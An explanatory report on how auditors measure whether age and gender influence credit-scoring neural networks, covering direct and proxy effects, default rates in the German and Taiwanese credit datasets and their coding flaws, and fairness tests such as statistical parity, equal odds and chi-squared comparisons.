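# Measuring how age and gender influence credit-scoring neural networks

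## What it means for age or gender to influence a credit score

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. It emerged in the United States in the late 1950s, in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the country's largest banks and card issuers used it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Some lenders now score applicants with neural networks, which are formulas with thousands or millions of numbers that a computer adjusts using the records of past borrowers.

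Age and gender are protected attributes, which are personal characteristics for which the law or an audit restricts different treatment. An auditor, who may work for a regulator, a university or the lender itself, wants to know whether either attribute influences the scores. But "influence" has three common meanings, and an attribute can influence a model's scores strongly in one sense and not at all in another.

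### From an application to a decision

A scoring model starts from what the lender knows about an applicant. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) lists income, assets, debt relative to income, occupation and payment records, along with loan terms such as size. The lender also needs records of past loans, classed as good if the borrower repaid as agreed and bad if not. Bad loans are scarce, and the Federal Reserve cites a traditional rule of thumb that the lender needs at least 1,500 of them.

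*PDx* (2025), a paper on forecasting defaults in digital lending, describes a small network for this job. It has one input node for each variable, three hidden layers of 150 units each, and a single output unit. A unit does very little. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero. The first hidden layer does this with the applicant's data, and each later layer does it with the 150 numbers from the layer before. The output unit takes one last weighted sum, z, which networks of this kind usually convert into a probability with the logistic function:

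p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 0.50, and a z of 1.39 gives 0.80. This probability of good credit is the score. (Some lenders predict the probability of default, which is one minus the score.)

The network learns its weights through training, which starts with arbitrary weights, compares the resulting probabilities with whether past borrowers repaid, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If borrowers under 25 repaid less often in the training data, the weights can come to reflect that, whether or not anyone at the lender intended it.

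The lender then compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. With a threshold of 0.75, it accepts an applicant who scores 0.80 and turns down one who scores 0.74. Lenders set their own thresholds based on how much risk they will accept, and many also use the score to set the interest rate.

### Why a network is harder to read than a scorecard

The traditional alternative is a points-based scorecard. Each value of each variable earns a fixed number of points, and the score is their sum. A typical scorecard has eight to fifteen variables, according to the Federal Reserve, so a person can read the whole model quickly. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in practice Using NDT Gen 3 with UK CRA data*, shows a variable whose bands are worth 0, 40, 60 and 75 points. Moving from the first band to the second adds 40 points for everybody. In a flexible model, the same move can raise one applicant's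 score a lot and lower another's. Miller's slides promote a product of the credit bureau Equifax, a neural network constrained to prevent such reversals, but ordinary networks allow them.

The effect of age can vary between applicants because a hidden unit can respond to a combination of inputs. For example, a hidden unit with a weight of 1 on "works part-time", a weight of 1 on "is under 25", and a constant of −1 outputs 1 for a part-time worker under 25 and 0 for everyone else. If the next layer puts a negative weight on that unit, being under 25 lowers the score for part-time workers but not for full-time workers, so no single number is "the effect of being under 25". The *PDx* design has 450 hidden units. With 20 input variables, it would have 48,601 weights and constants, and hardly any of them would mean anything on its own.

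Partly for this reason, neural networks have not replaced logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards. Logistic regression remains the default in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring in November 2024, though "AI" there need not mean a neural network. Some networks are nevertheless deployed at large scale. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) presents nuFormer, a network that predicts default from customers' transaction histories. Nubank, the Brazilian digital bank behind it, reports using it to underwrite credit in Brazil in *Nu Holdings Ltd Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Financial Results*.

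### Outcome gap, direct influence and indirect influence

Two models much simpler than any neural network are enough to show how the three meanings differ. Suppose 40% of a lender's applicants are women, and 50% of the women and 10% of the men work part-time.

- Model A gives everyone 0.80 and subtracts 0.12 for women.
- Model B ignores gender. It gives everyone 0.80 and subtracts 0.30 for part-time work.

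Under Model A, women average 0.68 and men 0.80. Under Model B, women average 0.80 − (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.65 and men average 0.80 − (0.1 × 0.30) = 0.77.

The **outcome gap** is the difference between groups in average score or acceptance rate. Both models have a gap of 12 percentage points in average score, so an auditor who sees only the size of the gap cannot tell the models apart.

**Direct influence** is the change in the score when only the protected attribute in the input changes. The flip test measures it by changing that attribute alone and scoring the application again. Changing the recorded gender on a woman's application to male raises the score from 0.68 to 0.80 under Model A and leaves it unchanged under Model B.

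**Indirect influence** is the effect of age or gender on the score through proxies. A proxy is a permitted variable, or a combination of them, that carries information about the protected attribute. In Model B the proxy is part-time work, because 20 of every 26 part-time applicants are women. The gap under Model B is the 0.30 penalty multiplied by the 40-point difference between women's and men's rates of part-time work. If those rates were equal, this gap would disappear, but the gap under Model A would not change.

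The standard historical example of indirect influence is redlining, in which American lenders left race out of the decision but used the applicant's zip code, a close proxy for race in a segregated city. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, use redlining to show that an attribute can influence a model that never refers to it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adds surnames and occupations as possible proxies. Variables can also reveal an attribute in combination even if none does so alone. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of income, sector and employment history, which together can reveal an applicant's gender.

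Two models with the same gap in average score can have different outcome gaps. The outcome gap can also depend on the threshold, which is not part of the model. At a threshold of 0.70, Model A accepts every man and rejects every woman, a gap of 100 percentage points. At 0.60, it accepts everyone, so the gap is 0. Model B accepts 90% of men and 50% of women at either threshold, a gap of 40 points.

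Gender can also influence scores when the gap is zero. A third model could add 0.12 for women and subtract 0.30 for part-time work. Men and women would both average 0.77, but the flip test would still change every score by 0.12.

Direct influence can also differ between applicants. Suppose that recording an applicant as a woman lowers z, the sum inside the logistic function, by 0.6 for every applicant. A score of 0.80 then drops to 0.69, but a score of 0.97 drops only to 0.95. In a network with interactions between inputs, the same change can raise one applicant's score and lower another's. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and Friedler, 2019) distinguishes influence on one person's outcome from influence in aggregate. Large individual effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero.

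Real lending can mix the direct and indirect routes. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, tried to separate them for race, using 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders denied Black applicants 7.9 percentage points more often. Rajamanickam estimates that about 77% of that difference came through financial variables such as debt relative to income, and that the other 23%, a little under 2 points, was direct. "Direct" has a looser meaning here than in a flip test. It means the difference that remains after equalising the available financial variables, so it could include the effect of a missing one.

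Showing that age or gender influences a score does not settle whether the influence is objectionable. Suppose part-time workers of both sexes repay 30 points less often. Model B is then accurate, and its gap reflects who works part-time. For this kind of reason, Hurlin and colleagues warn against treating a difference in approval rates as discrimination. The Federal Reserve study used a narrower test for a proxy. Its staff re-estimated their scoring model in ways that removed differences between groups, such as by using data from only one group, and looked for variables whose weights changed. Part-time work in Model B would pass that test if it predicted repayment equally well among men and among women, but it would still produce a 12-point gap.

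### Why age is harder to measure than gender

Most credit datasets record gender as one of two values, so an auditor has only one change to test. Because age is continuous, the auditor can compare 30 with 31, 25 with 60, or everyone under 25 with everyone else, and these comparisons can give conflicting results.

Measures of age's influence disagree most when the score does not change with age at a constant rate. Suppose the score rises by 10 points between the ages of 20 and 45 and falls by 10 points between 45 and 70. Comparing a 20-year-old with a 70-year-old would show no influence. Neural networks easily produce such changes in rate. For example, a ReLU unit with a weight of −1 on age and a constant of 30 outputs zero for anyone over 30, and its output increases as age falls below 30.

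The 2007 study faced this issue with real data. Federal Reserve staff matched the credit records of about 300,000 people to Social Security records. They could account for race with one adjustment per group, but for age they used a separate adjustment for every year from 18 to 75 and wider bands beyond that. Compared with the age-neutral version, their ordinary model gave similar or lower scores to people aged 19 and 20 and somewhat higher scores to people aged 21 to 29. The average for everyone under 30, which combines these two patterns, was 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

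Age is also linked to the length of a person's credit history, since a 22-year-old cannot have a 20-year-old account. When the staff dropped the average age of accounts from the scorecard for people with clean records and re-estimated it, the mean score of those under 30 rose by 5.4 points, and the difference between them and people aged 62 or older shrank by about a quarter. For most groups, dropping any single variable moved the mean by a point or less. The link between age and credit history also complicates the flip test. If an auditor changes a 50-year-old's recorded age to 20 but leaves 25 years of credit history in place, the test scores an applicant who could not exist.

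Those records contained no proxy for gender comparable to credit history. The variables most correlated with sex concerned department-store and retail accounts, and they were weak predictors of repayment. That finding applies to American credit-bureau data from 2003 and 2004. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) examined a Taiwanese dataset that includes marital status and credit limits, and partly reconstructed gender from the other variables. The reconstruction had an AUC of 0.65, which means that, given one random woman and one random man, it would rank them correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This modest leakage suggests that gender's proxies depend heavily on which variables the lender chooses to include.

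### What the auditor has to see

For each meaning of influence, the table gives the corresponding question, the minimum access needed to answer it, and the answers for gender in the two example models.

| Quantity | The auditor's question | Model A | Model B | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome gap | How far apart are the groups' average scores or acceptance rates? | 12 points | 12 points | Past scores or decisions, with each applicant's group |
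| Direct influence | How far would a score move if only the recorded gender changed? | 12 points | 0 | Queries to the model |
| Indirect influence | How much of gender's effect arrives through other variables? | 0 | 12 points | Queries, plus applicant data that link the other variables to gender |

An auditor who has only past decisions can compare acceptance rates but cannot test how the model would treat a hypothetical applicant. An auditor who can query the model can do both. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to also being able to inspect every part. Queries are enough to run the flip test and to compute Shapley values, which divide one prediction among its inputs. They can also be used to measure indirect influence. Adler and colleagues alter the other variables until the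 protected attribute cannot be predicted from them, run the altered data through the unchanged model, and record how much accuracy it loses.

Access to the network's weights allows other methods. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) list what full access adds, including gradients (how steeply the output responds to a small change in an input) and activations (the numbers that the hidden units pass on). They think serious scrutiny requires full access. Cen and Alur treat queries as the minimum an audit needs and would add more access case by case. The argument for full access is probably weaker for credit scoring than for chatbots, because a credit-scoring model has far fewer possible inputs, although 20 yes-or-no variables already allow more than a million different applicants.

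Measuring influence requires data about people as well as the model's weights. Model B's weights include a penalty for part-time work, but they don't show that most part-time applicants are women. Training data alone are not enough either, because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce models that behave quite differently.

Credit data often omit the applicant's group. American credit records include a date of birth but not sex, and lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants their sex (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had unusually good access to data from an American online lender, covering about 80,000 loans and every variable in its underwriting model, but they still had to estimate gender from first names. The lender also withheld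 its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, without gender, and found that it overestimated the risk of lending to women. A flip test would have missed this because neither model had gender as an input.

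## How good and bad credit vary by age and gender in the data

An auditor has to know how often women actually default before saying that a model overestimates the risk of lending to them, as Coots and colleagues did. That default rate is part of the ground-truth pattern, which is how often credit was good or bad in each age or gender group, according to the recorded outcomes. A group's bad rate is its number of bad loans divided by its total number of loans, and the gap between two groups is the difference between their bad rates.

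Lenders seldom publish such records, so researchers reuse a few public datasets. German Credit, one of the most popular, has 1,000 loans, of which 700 are good and 300 are bad. Another covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan.

### Gender in the German and Taiwanese records

In German Credit, 109 of the 310 people coded as women (35.16%) had bad credit, compared with 191 of the 690 coded as men (27.68%), a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Varley and Belle (2019), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, express the gap as a ratio, with women 27% more likely than men to have the bad label.

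In the Taiwanese data, unlike the German data, men defaulted more often than women. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the 11,888 men defaulted, compared with 20.8% of the 18,112 women. A network that gave women lower scores would fit the German records but not the Taiwanese ones, so an auditor cannot assume that a gender difference found in one dataset will hold in another.

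The datasets also record different events. The Taiwanese outcome is whether a customer defaulted on the next month's payment, in October 2005. The original documentation is less clear about the German outcome, and Varley and Belle treat it as somebody's assessment of the borrower's risk, which could reflect that person's prejudices. But the label actually records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset. Lenders' own scorecards typically predict default within a year, where default means 90 consecutive days without repayment, according to Moldovan's *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022). The same borrower could be bad under one of these definitions and good under another, so men's bad rates of 28% in the German data and 24% in the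 Taiwanese data do not mean that the German men were riskier customers.

These gaps also don't isolate gender from the variables related to it. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend statistically on each other, to each dataset. In German Credit, the network linked sex directly to age. If the people coded as women were younger on average, part of the 7.5-point gap would be due to age. In the Taiwanese data, sex, education and marital status depended on each other, while default depended directly on the customer's credit limit and on whether they had paid on time in July.

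### How the age gap depends on the cut-off

In German Credit, age is more strongly related to the outcome than gender is. Le Quy and colleagues split the borrowers at 25, as several earlier fairness papers had done. Of the 190 people aged 25 or under, 42.1% had bad credit, compared with 27.2% of the 810 older people. This 14.9-point gap is twice the gender gap.

Kingsman (2021), in *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms*, instead compared people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. The published counts need correcting because their column headings give German Credit 700 bad and 300 good credits, the reverse of the totals in the UCI repository and the survey by Le Quy and colleagues. This mistake is easy to make because conventions differ. In the survey, for example, the "positive" outcome is good credit in the German data and default in the Taiwanese data. The mistake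 reverses the gender pattern, and Kingsman concludes that women had good outcomes more often than men.

The rows of Kingsman's age table also appear to be swapped. The table lists 194 people between 25 and 60, and 806 outside that range. At most 190 people in the dataset are under 25, so at least 616 would have to be over 60. The rows also seem to be swapped in Kingsman's table for a Portuguese bank's marketing data, which lists 1,978 of 41,188 people as between 25 and 60. Le Quy and colleagues count 43,214 of 45,211 in that age range in a slightly larger version of the dataset.

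With the rows and columns corrected, 71 of the 194 people outside the 25–60 band (36.6%) had bad credit, compared with 229 of the 806 inside it (28.4%). Kingsman is right that people inside the band did better, because the two errors cancel out. The gap is 8.2 points, little more than half the gap found by splitting the same 1,000 loans at age 25.

The band produces a smaller gap because it moves the 25-year-olds into the main group and adds borrowers over 60 to the vulnerable group. The vulnerable group grows from 190 to 194, so there must be four more borrowers over 60 than 25-year-olds. But its bad loans fall from 80 to 71, so the borrowers over 60 had nine fewer bad loans than the 25-year-olds. Combining older borrowers with people under 25 hides some of the difference between young and middle-aged borrowers.

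Moldovan's dataset of 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank raises the question of where a single cut-off should go. Age was the variable most strongly associated with default there, and the statistics pointed to a split at 23. Moldovan nevertheless used 25, for comparability with other studies. People under 25 made up 4.09% of borrowers, and their rate of good outcomes was about 20 points lower than that of older borrowers. Moldovan does not list the two bad rates, but they follow from the overall bad rate of 5.7%. If r is the bad rate of the older group, then

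0.0409 × (r + 0.20) + 0.9591 × r = 0.057

which gives an r of about 0.05. So roughly 5% of older borrowers defaulted and 25% of younger ones.

It can even be unclear which age group includes 25-year-olds. Moldovan describes the young group as under 25 in both datasets, but gives its share of German Credit as 19%, which is the share aged 25 *or* under in Le Quy and colleagues' count. However, the gaps Moldovan reports for German Credit, 12.6 points in the training data and 13.4 points in the test data, are both below the 14.9 points for the full dataset, which suggests that the 25-year-olds were in the older group.

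| Dataset | Groups compared | Bad rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Coded as women / coded as men | 35.2% / 27.7% | 7.5 |
| German Credit | 25 or under / over 25 | 42.1% / 27.2% | 14.9 |
| German Credit | Outside 25–60 / 25 to 60 | 36.6% / 28.4% | 8.2 |
| Romanian loans | Under 25 / 25 or over | about 25% / about 5% | about 20 |
| Taiwanese cards | Women / men | 20.8% / 24.2% | −3.4 |

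The table has no age comparison for Taiwan. The dataset gives each customer's age, from 21 to 79, but Le Quy and colleagues do not break down defaults by age. They list sex, education and marital status as the dataset's protected attributes.

An auditor who tries several age cut-offs and reports the one with the largest gap will tend to exaggerate the effect of age. Choosing the cut-off in advance avoids this, as does reporting the bad rate for several narrow age bands. However, in a dataset this small, narrow bands contain few borrowers, so their bad rates are less reliable. With 190 young borrowers, one more bad loan raises the group's bad rate by about half a percentage point, and chance alone could change it by several points, which is why auditors use significance tests.

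### Why German Credit does not reliably record gender

The German gender figures have a more basic problem, which is that many of the people coded as women may be men. German Credit has no separate field for sex. It has one field for "personal status and sex", and the traditional code list, of which the university WU Vienna hosts a copy, gives it five possible values:

- A91: male, divorced or separated
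- A92: female, divorced, separated or married
- A93: male, single
- A94: male, married or widowed
- A95: female, single

Going by this list, sex is simple to recover by ignoring marital status. Le Quy and colleagues did so, as did Varley and Belle.

But the list is wrong. In 2019, Ulrike Grömping of the Beuth University of Applied Sciences Berlin traced the data back to older German sources in a report, *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*. The UCI repository now hosts the corrected version alongside the original, and describes the errors in the original coding as severe. Its documentation for this field states that "sex cannot be recovered from the variable". The second code, which the traditional list reserves for women who are divorced, separated or married, also covers single men. The code table also does not place widows in any of the female categories.

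This could change the gender gap by a lot. Suppose that 150 of the 310 people coded as women were single men, and that everyone else's code was right. If 60 of those 150 men had bad credit, the real figures would be 49 of 160 women (30.6%) and 251 of 840 men (29.9%), and the gap would almost disappear. If only 40 of them had bad credit, the figures would be 69 of 160 women (43.1%) and 231 of 840 men (27.5%), and the gap would roughly double. We cannot tell from the data which is closer to the truth. The 7.5-point gap is a real difference between the two sets of codes, and a network can learn it, but it is not evidence about how women and men repaid.

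Researchers still use the old list. In *First-See-Then-Design*, a paper at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in grouping the original dataset's personal-status categories into male and female. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 124 units to predict good credit. It correctly classified 98% of the loans it had trained on and 72% of the others. Since 70% of the loans in German Credit are good, a model that accepted everyone would do almost as well on new applicants. Gupta and colleagues use the network to study trade-offs between a lender's profit and fairness to borrowers, and their theoretical results don't depend on this dataset. But their results on German Credit describe fairness between two sets of personal-status codes, and it is unclear how far they apply to women and men.

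The age figures do not have this problem, because German Credit records age as a number of years. The Taiwanese data record sex and marital status in separate fields. They are therefore the better choice for testing gender, while German Credit is more useful for age.

### Why the bad rates in German Credit are too high

Thirty percent of the loans in German Credit went bad, a much higher share than in the bank's actual lending. According to the UCI repository, bad credits were heavily oversampled. Oversampling is a sensible way to give a model enough bad loans to learn from, but it inflates both the overall bad rate and the gaps between groups.

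The size of the effect depends on the bank's true bad rate. If the compilers drew at random from the good loans and at random from the bad ones, a group's bad rate among all the bank's loans would be

b / (b + k × g)

where b and g are the group's bad and good loans in the sample, and k is the number of good loans that each sampled good loan stands for, relative to each bad one. Suppose that 5% of the bank's loans went bad. The 300 bad loans would then belong with 5,700 good ones instead of 700, so k would be 5,700 / 700, or about 8.1. The bad rate would be 6.2% for people coded as women and 4.5% for people coded as men. For those aged 25 or under it would be 8.2%, and for those over 25 it would be 4.4%. The age gap would shrink from 14.9 points to 3.8, and the gender gap from 7.5 points to less than 2.

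The ratios between groups change much less. In the sample, people aged 25 or under are 1.6 times as likely as older people to have bad credit, and after the adjustment they are 1.9 times as likely. An auditor checking a network trained on German Credit should compare its scores with the unadjusted rates, because the network learned from those. Anyone who wants to know how much riskier young borrowers were for the bank needs the adjusted rates.

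### Outcomes that the records leave out

Hurlin and colleagues point out that lenders observe default only among clients who were granted a loan, and that these clients are not a random sample of the population. This is known as the selective labels problem. It affects both German Credit, which is a sample of credits the bank granted, and the Taiwanese data, in which everyone already had a card.

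Selective labels can create a gap in recorded bad rates between groups that are equally risky. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and 20% of each group would default if they got one. The lender is stricter with women and accepts only the 500 who look safest, of whom 50 default. It accepts 900 of the men, of whom 162 default. The recorded bad rates are then 10% for women and 18% for men. A model trained on these records could learn to favour women because the lender had discriminated against them.

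The same process can hide a real gap or reverse it. The lower default rate among Taiwanese women might mean women were more reliable customers, or the banks had been choosier about which women received cards, or both. The dataset has no rejected applicants, so researchers cannot use it to separate these explanations. For the same reason, an auditor can check a model's scores against recorded outcomes only for the kinds of people the lender accepted in the past. If the lender rejected nearly all part-time workers under 25, the auditor has little evidence on whether a low score for them is accurate.

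Lenders also influence whether the loans they do make are repaid. *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, a case study of German Credit by Kanubala, Valera and Gupta, argues that the amount and duration of a loan are part of the lender's decision and may themselves involve discrimination. Before interest, a loan of 2,400 marks costs 200 marks a month over one year and 100 a month over two. If a bank gave young borrowers shorter terms than older borrowers with the same income, more of them would probably miss payments, and the records would make young people look less reliable.

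An auditor can compare only loans of the same size and duration, which removes the effect of the terms but also hides any discrimination in how the bank set them. Or the auditor can compare all loans, which treats the effect of harsh terms as a trait of the borrowers. The Taiwanese data present the same problem, because customers with higher credit limits defaulted less often. Low limits may have made debts harder to manage, but it is at least as likely that the banks gave low limits to customers they already considered risky.

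Finally, the records are old. The German loans date from 1973 to 1975, and one variable is whether the borrower had a registered landline telephone, which indicated more about a household then than it does now. The Taiwanese data are from 2005. Recorded outcomes depend on who applied, whom the lender accepted and on what terms, and all three may have changed since. Both datasets are still useful for testing whether a method can detect a pattern that a network could have learned, but they are poor evidence about whether young people or women are riskier borrowers today.

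## Comparing decisions between groups

An auditor who knows how often each group repaid can check whether a model's decisions show the same pattern. The check is the same for a neural network as for a scorecard. The difficulty is choosing what to compare. Hurlin and colleagues count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine-learning literature and identify a few as particularly relevant to lending.

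### Five definitions of equal treatment

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 60 of the women and 80 of the men would repay. In each group, the model accepts 90% of the people who would repay and 40% of those who would not. It therefore accepts 54 + 16 = 70 women and 72 + 8 = 80 men.

**Statistical parity** requires equal acceptance rates:

P(accepted | woman) = P(accepted | man)

Statistical parity requires that women, or people under 25, get loans as often as everyone else, regardless of who repays. This model fails by 10 points. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would accept 60 women and 80 men and fail by 20 points. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) note in *Fair Models in Credit* that a perfect model can fail statistical parity but always satisfies fairness definitions based on errors.

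**Conditional statistical parity** requires equal acceptance rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, X:

P(accepted | woman, X = x) = P(accepted | man, X = x)

If X is income, the auditor learns whether young applicants do worse than older applicants who earn the same. In an example from *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), X is a credit score. That can work if the score comes from another source, such as a credit bureau. But if it is the model's own score and the lender uses one threshold for everyone, the model passes automatically, because two people with the same score always get the same decision.

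**Equal odds** compares people who had the same outcome:

P(accepted | woman, good) = P(accepted | man, good)

P(accepted | woman, bad) = P(accepted | man, bad)

The example passes, with rates of 90% and 40% for both sexes. **Equal opportunity** requires only the first of these equations. An auditor can use it to check whether the model rejects reliable young borrowers more often than reliable older ones. Kim and colleagues prefer equal odds for credit, partly because a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower too. Both definitions need repayment records, so an auditor can usually check them only for people who received loans.

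**Sufficiency** requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone:

P(good | woman, score = s) = P(good | man, score = s)

If women with a score of 0.80 repay more often than men with the same score, the model underrates women. Lenders often check whether women and men repay at the same rate within bands of scores, or among everyone above the threshold. In the example, 54 of the 70 accepted women repay (77%), compared with 72 of the 80 accepted men (90%), so the model fails the second check.

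The model passes equal odds and fails the other two unconditional definitions because women and men in the example repay at different rates. When repayment rates differ, no model can satisfy statistical parity, equal odds and sufficiency at once. Because a model will nearly always pass one definition and fail another, an auditor has to decide which one matters before looking at the results.

### The four-fifths ratio and the chi-squared test

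Acceptance rates are rarely exactly equal, so the auditor has to decide how large a gap matters. A common rule of thumb comes from the 1978 American guidelines on hiring. It divides the lower acceptance rate by the higher one and treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. The example above has a ratio of 70 / 80 = 0.875, so it passes.

A chi-squared test instead asks how easily chance could produce the gap. German Credit's recorded outcomes show how it works, if we treat them as the decisions of an imaginary model that accepted only the good borrowers. Of the 310 people coded as women, 201 had good credit (64.8%), compared with 499 of the 690 coded as men (72.3%). The ratio is 0.90. If the codes had nothing to do with credit, we would expect 70% of each group to be good, which is 217 women and 483 men. All four counts (good and bad, women and men) are 16 away from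 what we would expect, so

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 16²/217 + 16²/93 + 16²/483 + 16²/207 ≈ 5.7

Chance alone would produce a value this high about 1.7% of the time (p ≈ 0.017). The difference is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, but it comfortably passes the four-fifths rule.

The age gap fails both checks. Of the borrowers aged 25 or under, 57.9% had good credit, compared with 72.8% of older borrowers. The ratio of these rates is 0.795, just below the limit, and χ² is about 16.4 (p < 0.0001).

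The two checks can disagree because the ratio measures the size of a gap and the test measures the evidence that the gap is real. With the same gender rates, the ratio would be 0.90 for either 100 or 10,000 loans. But χ² would be about 0.57 for 100 loans, which chance could easily produce, and about 57 for 10,000.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. A lender that accepts 98% of men and 90% of women has an acceptance ratio of 0.92, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

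### Six types of model, with and without gender

Hurlin and colleagues used chi-squared tests to compare six types of model trained on German Credit. These were logistic regression, a decision tree, two methods that combine many trees (random forest and XGBoost), a support vector machine, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. They trained each model with and without gender as an input. To test conditional parity, they used an algorithm to group borrowers with similar characteristics into two classes, then combined the results from both classes.

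The table gives the p-values for statistical parity, and a value below 0.05 counts as a failure. The last column is for the second dataset, the Taiwanese credit-card records.

| Model | German Credit, with gender | German Credit, without gender | Taiwan, without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0003 | 0.0734 | 0.1440 |
| Decision tree | 0.0097 | 0.5310 | 0.1114 |
| Random forest | 0.0349 | 0.1206 | 0.0691 |
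| XGBoost | below 0.0001 | 0.0965 | 0.0218 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0041 | 0.2913 | 0.1971 |
| Neural network | 0.0041 | 0.0067 | 0.0494 |

With gender as an input, all six models failed both statistical parity and conditional parity. They did better on the definitions that account for repayment. For example, only XGBoost failed equal opportunity, and only the decision tree failed sufficiency. Across six definitions, including the second half of equal odds tested alone, the models failed 18 of 36 tests. Hurlin and colleagues had selected only models that used gender, so these failures were to be expected.

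Without gender, the models passed 34 of the 36 tests. The neural network failed the other two, statistical parity (p = 0.0067) and conditional parity (p = 0.0048). It easily passed equal opportunity (p = 0.66), so there was no sign that it rejected good borrowers of one gender more often than the other.

Even if every model were fair, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average, so these results call for caution. The network's result is stronger than a typical false alarm. If all six models satisfied statistical parity, the chance of any of them getting a p-value as low as 0.0067 would be at most 4%. But the two failures are closely related, so they count as little more than one finding.

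The passes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the dataset is small. If a model accepts 80% of the borrowers in German Credit, the gap in acceptance rates between the 310 women and 690 men must exceed about 5.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. Logistic regression and XGBoost, with p-values below 0.10, might well have failed on a larger dataset. By the same calculation, the network's p-value implies a gap of roughly 7 or 8 points, close to the 7.5 points in the recorded outcomes.

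That similarity matters because Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested these models on the same 1,000 loans. A network that memorises its training data will reproduce the outcomes in it, including any gap between groups. The researchers examined this problem by building decision trees from the Taiwanese data and testing them on the same 2,075 customers. The p-value for statistical parity was 0.07 for a tree trained on those customers and 0.64 for one trained without them.

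Their main Taiwanese results avoid the problem because they trained the models on 17,408 customers and tested them on 8,575 others. The network again failed statistical parity, though narrowly (p = 0.0494). XGBoost failed both statistical parity and equal opportunity, and every model passed conditional parity. With this many customers, a gap of less than 2 points can be statistically significant, so a model that fails in Taiwan may have a smaller gap than one that passes in Germany. The p-values also don't show which gender a model favoured.

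Hurlin and colleagues attribute the many passes in Taiwan to gender having no significant correlation with default. This seems inconsistent with the full dataset of 30,000 customers, in which men defaulted 3.4 percentage points more often than women. A chi-squared test gives a value of about 48, far larger than chance would be likely to produce, so the correlation is weak but clear. A more likely explanation is that gender was not useful enough to most of the models to produce a large gap.

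### Finding the variables behind a gap

When a model fails the chi-squared test without having gender as an input, the gap must come from other variables. Hurlin and colleagues look for them with a *fairness partial dependence plot*. The auditor gives every applicant the same value of one variable, such as a loan duration of 12 months, so that it can't carry information about gender, and leaves the other variables unchanged. The auditor then reruns the model and repeats the test. Doing this for every possible value of the variable gives a curve of p-values. If the model passes at any point on the curve, the variable is a "candidate" for having caused the failure.

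They demonstrated the plot on a version of their decision tree that had slightly different settings and had failed statistical parity (p = 0.02). The plot identified six candidates: loan duration, credit history, purpose, savings, current account status, and whether the applicant had a telephone. The telephone was a surprise because it was only weakly related to both gender and repayment. Treating everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value to 0.52 and barely reduced the tree's accuracy.

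Deleting a variable and retraining the tree was less reliable. Deleting credit history, purpose or savings still produced a tree that failed. Retraining lets a model replace the missing variable with others that carry similar information.

However, a variable can become a candidate for a reason unrelated to gender. Setting every loan's duration to 8 months made the tree accept 960 of the 1,000 applicants, up from 828, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room for a gap between men and women. Giving everyone a particular credit history raised the p-value to 0.52, but it also raised the number of accepted applicants to 887. When Hurlin and colleagues adjusted the threshold to bring that number back down to 840, the p-value fell to 0.02 and the tree failed the test again. An auditor who uses this plot should therefore hold the acceptance rate roughly constant. The published examples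 use decision trees and XGBoost, so it is less clear how informative the plots would be for a neural network.

### Networks tested for both age and gender

Few studies report both the age gap and the gender gap for the same network. In those that do, the age gap tends to be larger. In *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, Yang and Vasistha (2026) trained graph neural networks, which pass information between linked records such as a customer's past loans and payments. Their data covered 307,511 applicants to the lender Home Credit. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the networks flagged 31.7% of one gender as likely to default and 38.9% of the other. Across three age groups, it flagged 54.9%, 36.0% and 22.5%.

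If the lender rejected everyone the network flagged, the acceptance ratio would be 0.89 for gender, which passes the four-fifths rule, and 0.58 for age, which fails badly. But only about 8% of the applicants defaulted, so a lender would probably choose a threshold that flagged far fewer people, and the gaps would change.

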